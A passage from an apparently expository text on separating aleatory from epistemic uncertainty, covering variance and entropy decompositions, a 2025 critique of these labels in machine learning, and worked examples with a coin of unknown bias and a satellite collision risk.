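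Whichever calculus is used for the outer layer, someone has to decide which uncertainties belong there. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that this depends on the model. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The outcome of roulette counts as chance for most players, for example, but Thorp and Shannon's device let them reduce part of the uncertainty. Ferson wants to treat the two kinds differently, but reaches nearly the same conclusion about a noisy sensor and admits that, on close inspection, separating them is "like dividing ice from snow". The sensor's noise is variation across repeated readings of one fixed quantity, but it is ignorance for someone who wants to know the quantity, because averaging many readings removes it.

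### Splitting the uncertainty of a prediction

For the training course, the prediction for a second study of the same course had a variance of 1.5, which is the study's error variance of 1 plus the posterior variance of 0.5. In general,

variance of a prediction = average noise variance + variance due to the unknown parameter.

More studies of the same course shrink the second term, to 0.33 after two studies and 0.1 after nine, but leave the first term at 1. People usually label the first term aleatory and the second epistemic. On Hennig's reading, though, the 0.5 also describes variation between courses with the same estimate. The first term may be reducible too. If part of it comes from differences in how much the trainees already knew, a researcher can remove that part by testing them beforehand.

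Machine-learning researchers often use entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a distribution in bits, to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the field uses each label for several quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean any of the following, which can all differ: the spread in the training data, the spread in the data used to evaluate a model, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data, or a number calculated from the current model.

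If someone thinks the coin of unknown origin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 0.8 chance of heads, the next toss has an entropy of 0.93 bits. A fair coin has 1 bit and a 0.8 coin has 0.72, so the average noise is 0.86 and the standard split assigns the remaining 0.07 to ignorance. But after endless tosses, this person would be left with either 1 bit or 0.72, not 0.86. If the coin instead landed heads one time in ten, someone who had allowed for that possibility would end up with 0.47. The 0.86 is only an estimate of the entropy that will remain, and it depends on the current model being about right. Bickford Smith and colleagues show in simple simulations that such estimates can be badly wrong when there is little data.

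Their alternative defines the uncertainty in a set of beliefs as the loss a person expects after choosing the best action under those beliefs. This is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a prediction, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens. The reducible part of the uncertainty is how much the expected loss would fall with more data, which depends on what data the person will collect and how they will learn from it.

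For the satellite with an error of 200 metres, the probability of collision was 0.0012. If better tracking by tomorrow will cut the error to 10 metres, the operator should usually wait, since the probability will then almost certainly drop to nearly zero or rise sharply. If the 0.0012 came instead from the tumbling satellite and its random thruster, tracking before the thruster fires would not change it. The operator can treat the two cases alike only if they must act now.
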